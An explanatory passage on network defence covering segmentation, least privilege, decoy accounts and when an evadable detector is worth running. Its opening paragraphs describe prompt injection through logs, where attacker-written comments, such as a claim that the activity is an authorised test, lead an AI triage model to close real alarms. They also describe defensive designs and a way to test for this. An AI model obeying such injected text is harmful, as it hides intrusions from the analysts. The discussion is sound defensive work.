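The risk is that the attacker writes some of the text the model reads. File names, command lines and web requests end up in logs, and a language model receives them in the same form as its instructions. An attacker could include a comment that describes the activity as an authorised test. If such text made the model close nine out of ten real alarms, the team would be back to finding about one attack a day. The closed alarms would also be gone from the queue, where an analyst might have found them later.

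Defenders can mark log text as untrusted, but a model may still follow instructions in it. A safer design lets the model summarise alarms and move them up the queue, but not close them. Software can also check the model's conclusion against facts the attacker did not write, such as which machine opened a connection. To measure the remaining risk, a tester would have to compare the model's verdicts on the same attacks with and without misleading text, and record how many real alarms it closes.

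### Controls that do not depend on recognising an attack

Some controls apply the same rule to everyone, so nobody has to pick out a few attacks from millions of events. Segmentation, for example, divides a network into parts and limits the connections between them. Suppose an intruder takes over a sales laptop on a network of 2,000 machines. Without segmentation, the laptop may be able to contact all the others. If the defender divides the network into 20 equal segments, the laptop can contact only the 99 others in its segment and whatever shared servers its users need. A firewall blocks its connection to the payroll server whether or not the packets look suspicious.

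Least privilege means giving each account and program only the access it needs, so a stolen sales password does not open the payroll system. This matters because many intruders start with stolen credentials. However, neither control stops an intruder from misusing the account's legitimate access. Both also take continual work, because people change jobs, new software needs new connections and temporary exceptions tend to remain.

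These controls can also help detection by forcing the intruder to take more steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm that somebody investigates, ten steps give an 18% chance of discovery and twenty give 33%.

A decoy account is one that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any login is suspicious, however ordinary its timing and packet sizes. False alarms still occur, for instance when an inventory program tries every account. Suppose this happens once a month, there is one intrusion a year, and the intruder has a 30% chance of trying the decoy. Only about 2% of the alarms would be real, but an analyst could investigate every one because there would be about twelve a year.

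An intruder who recognises the decoy account can avoid it or deliberately use it to cause a distraction. The account must also have no useful access, or it becomes another way in.

The table compares the remedies by their main cost and by the protection that remains if the detectors miss the intruder.

| Remedy | Main cost | Protection if the detectors miss the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the composition rule | Labelled feedback, including on suppressed alarms | None |
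| Retraining | Fresh, trustworthy data | None |
| Random choice of detector | Several detectors to maintain | None, though a later step may meet a different detector |
| Judging whole campaigns | Linking and storing events | Later steps may still raise an alarm |
| Automated triage | Checking for wrongly closed alarms | None |
| Segmentation | Maintaining rules and fixing blocked work | The intruder can reach fewer machines |
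| Least privilege | Reviewing access as roles change | A stolen account gives less access |
| Decoy accounts | Keeping them believable and harmless | An alarm if the intruder tries one |

An organisation with few analysts should probably start with segmentation and least privilege, since these work without constant monitoring. Decoys add little work for analysts because they cause so few alarms. The other remedies make more sense once the organisation has people to label data and investigate alarms.

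### When a vulnerable detector is still worth running

A detector that an adversary can evade may still catch careless intruders and force careful ones to spend more time. The four-part system raised three to eight false alarms for each attack it caught when the attacker altered only the attacks, and about a thousand when the attacker altered all traffic. The system is worth running in both cases if a missed attack is as bad as 2,000 false alarms and there are enough analysts to check the alarms.

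Preventive controls change this calculation because they reduce the harm from a missed attack. If segmentation lowers that harm to the equivalent of 500 false alarms, the system is still worth running against the first attacker, but not against one who alters all traffic. In that case, the defender can stop sending the system's alarms to analysts during a flood but keep recording them. If a decoy account or an employee's report later reveals an intruder, the analysts can search those records for alarms about the same machine.
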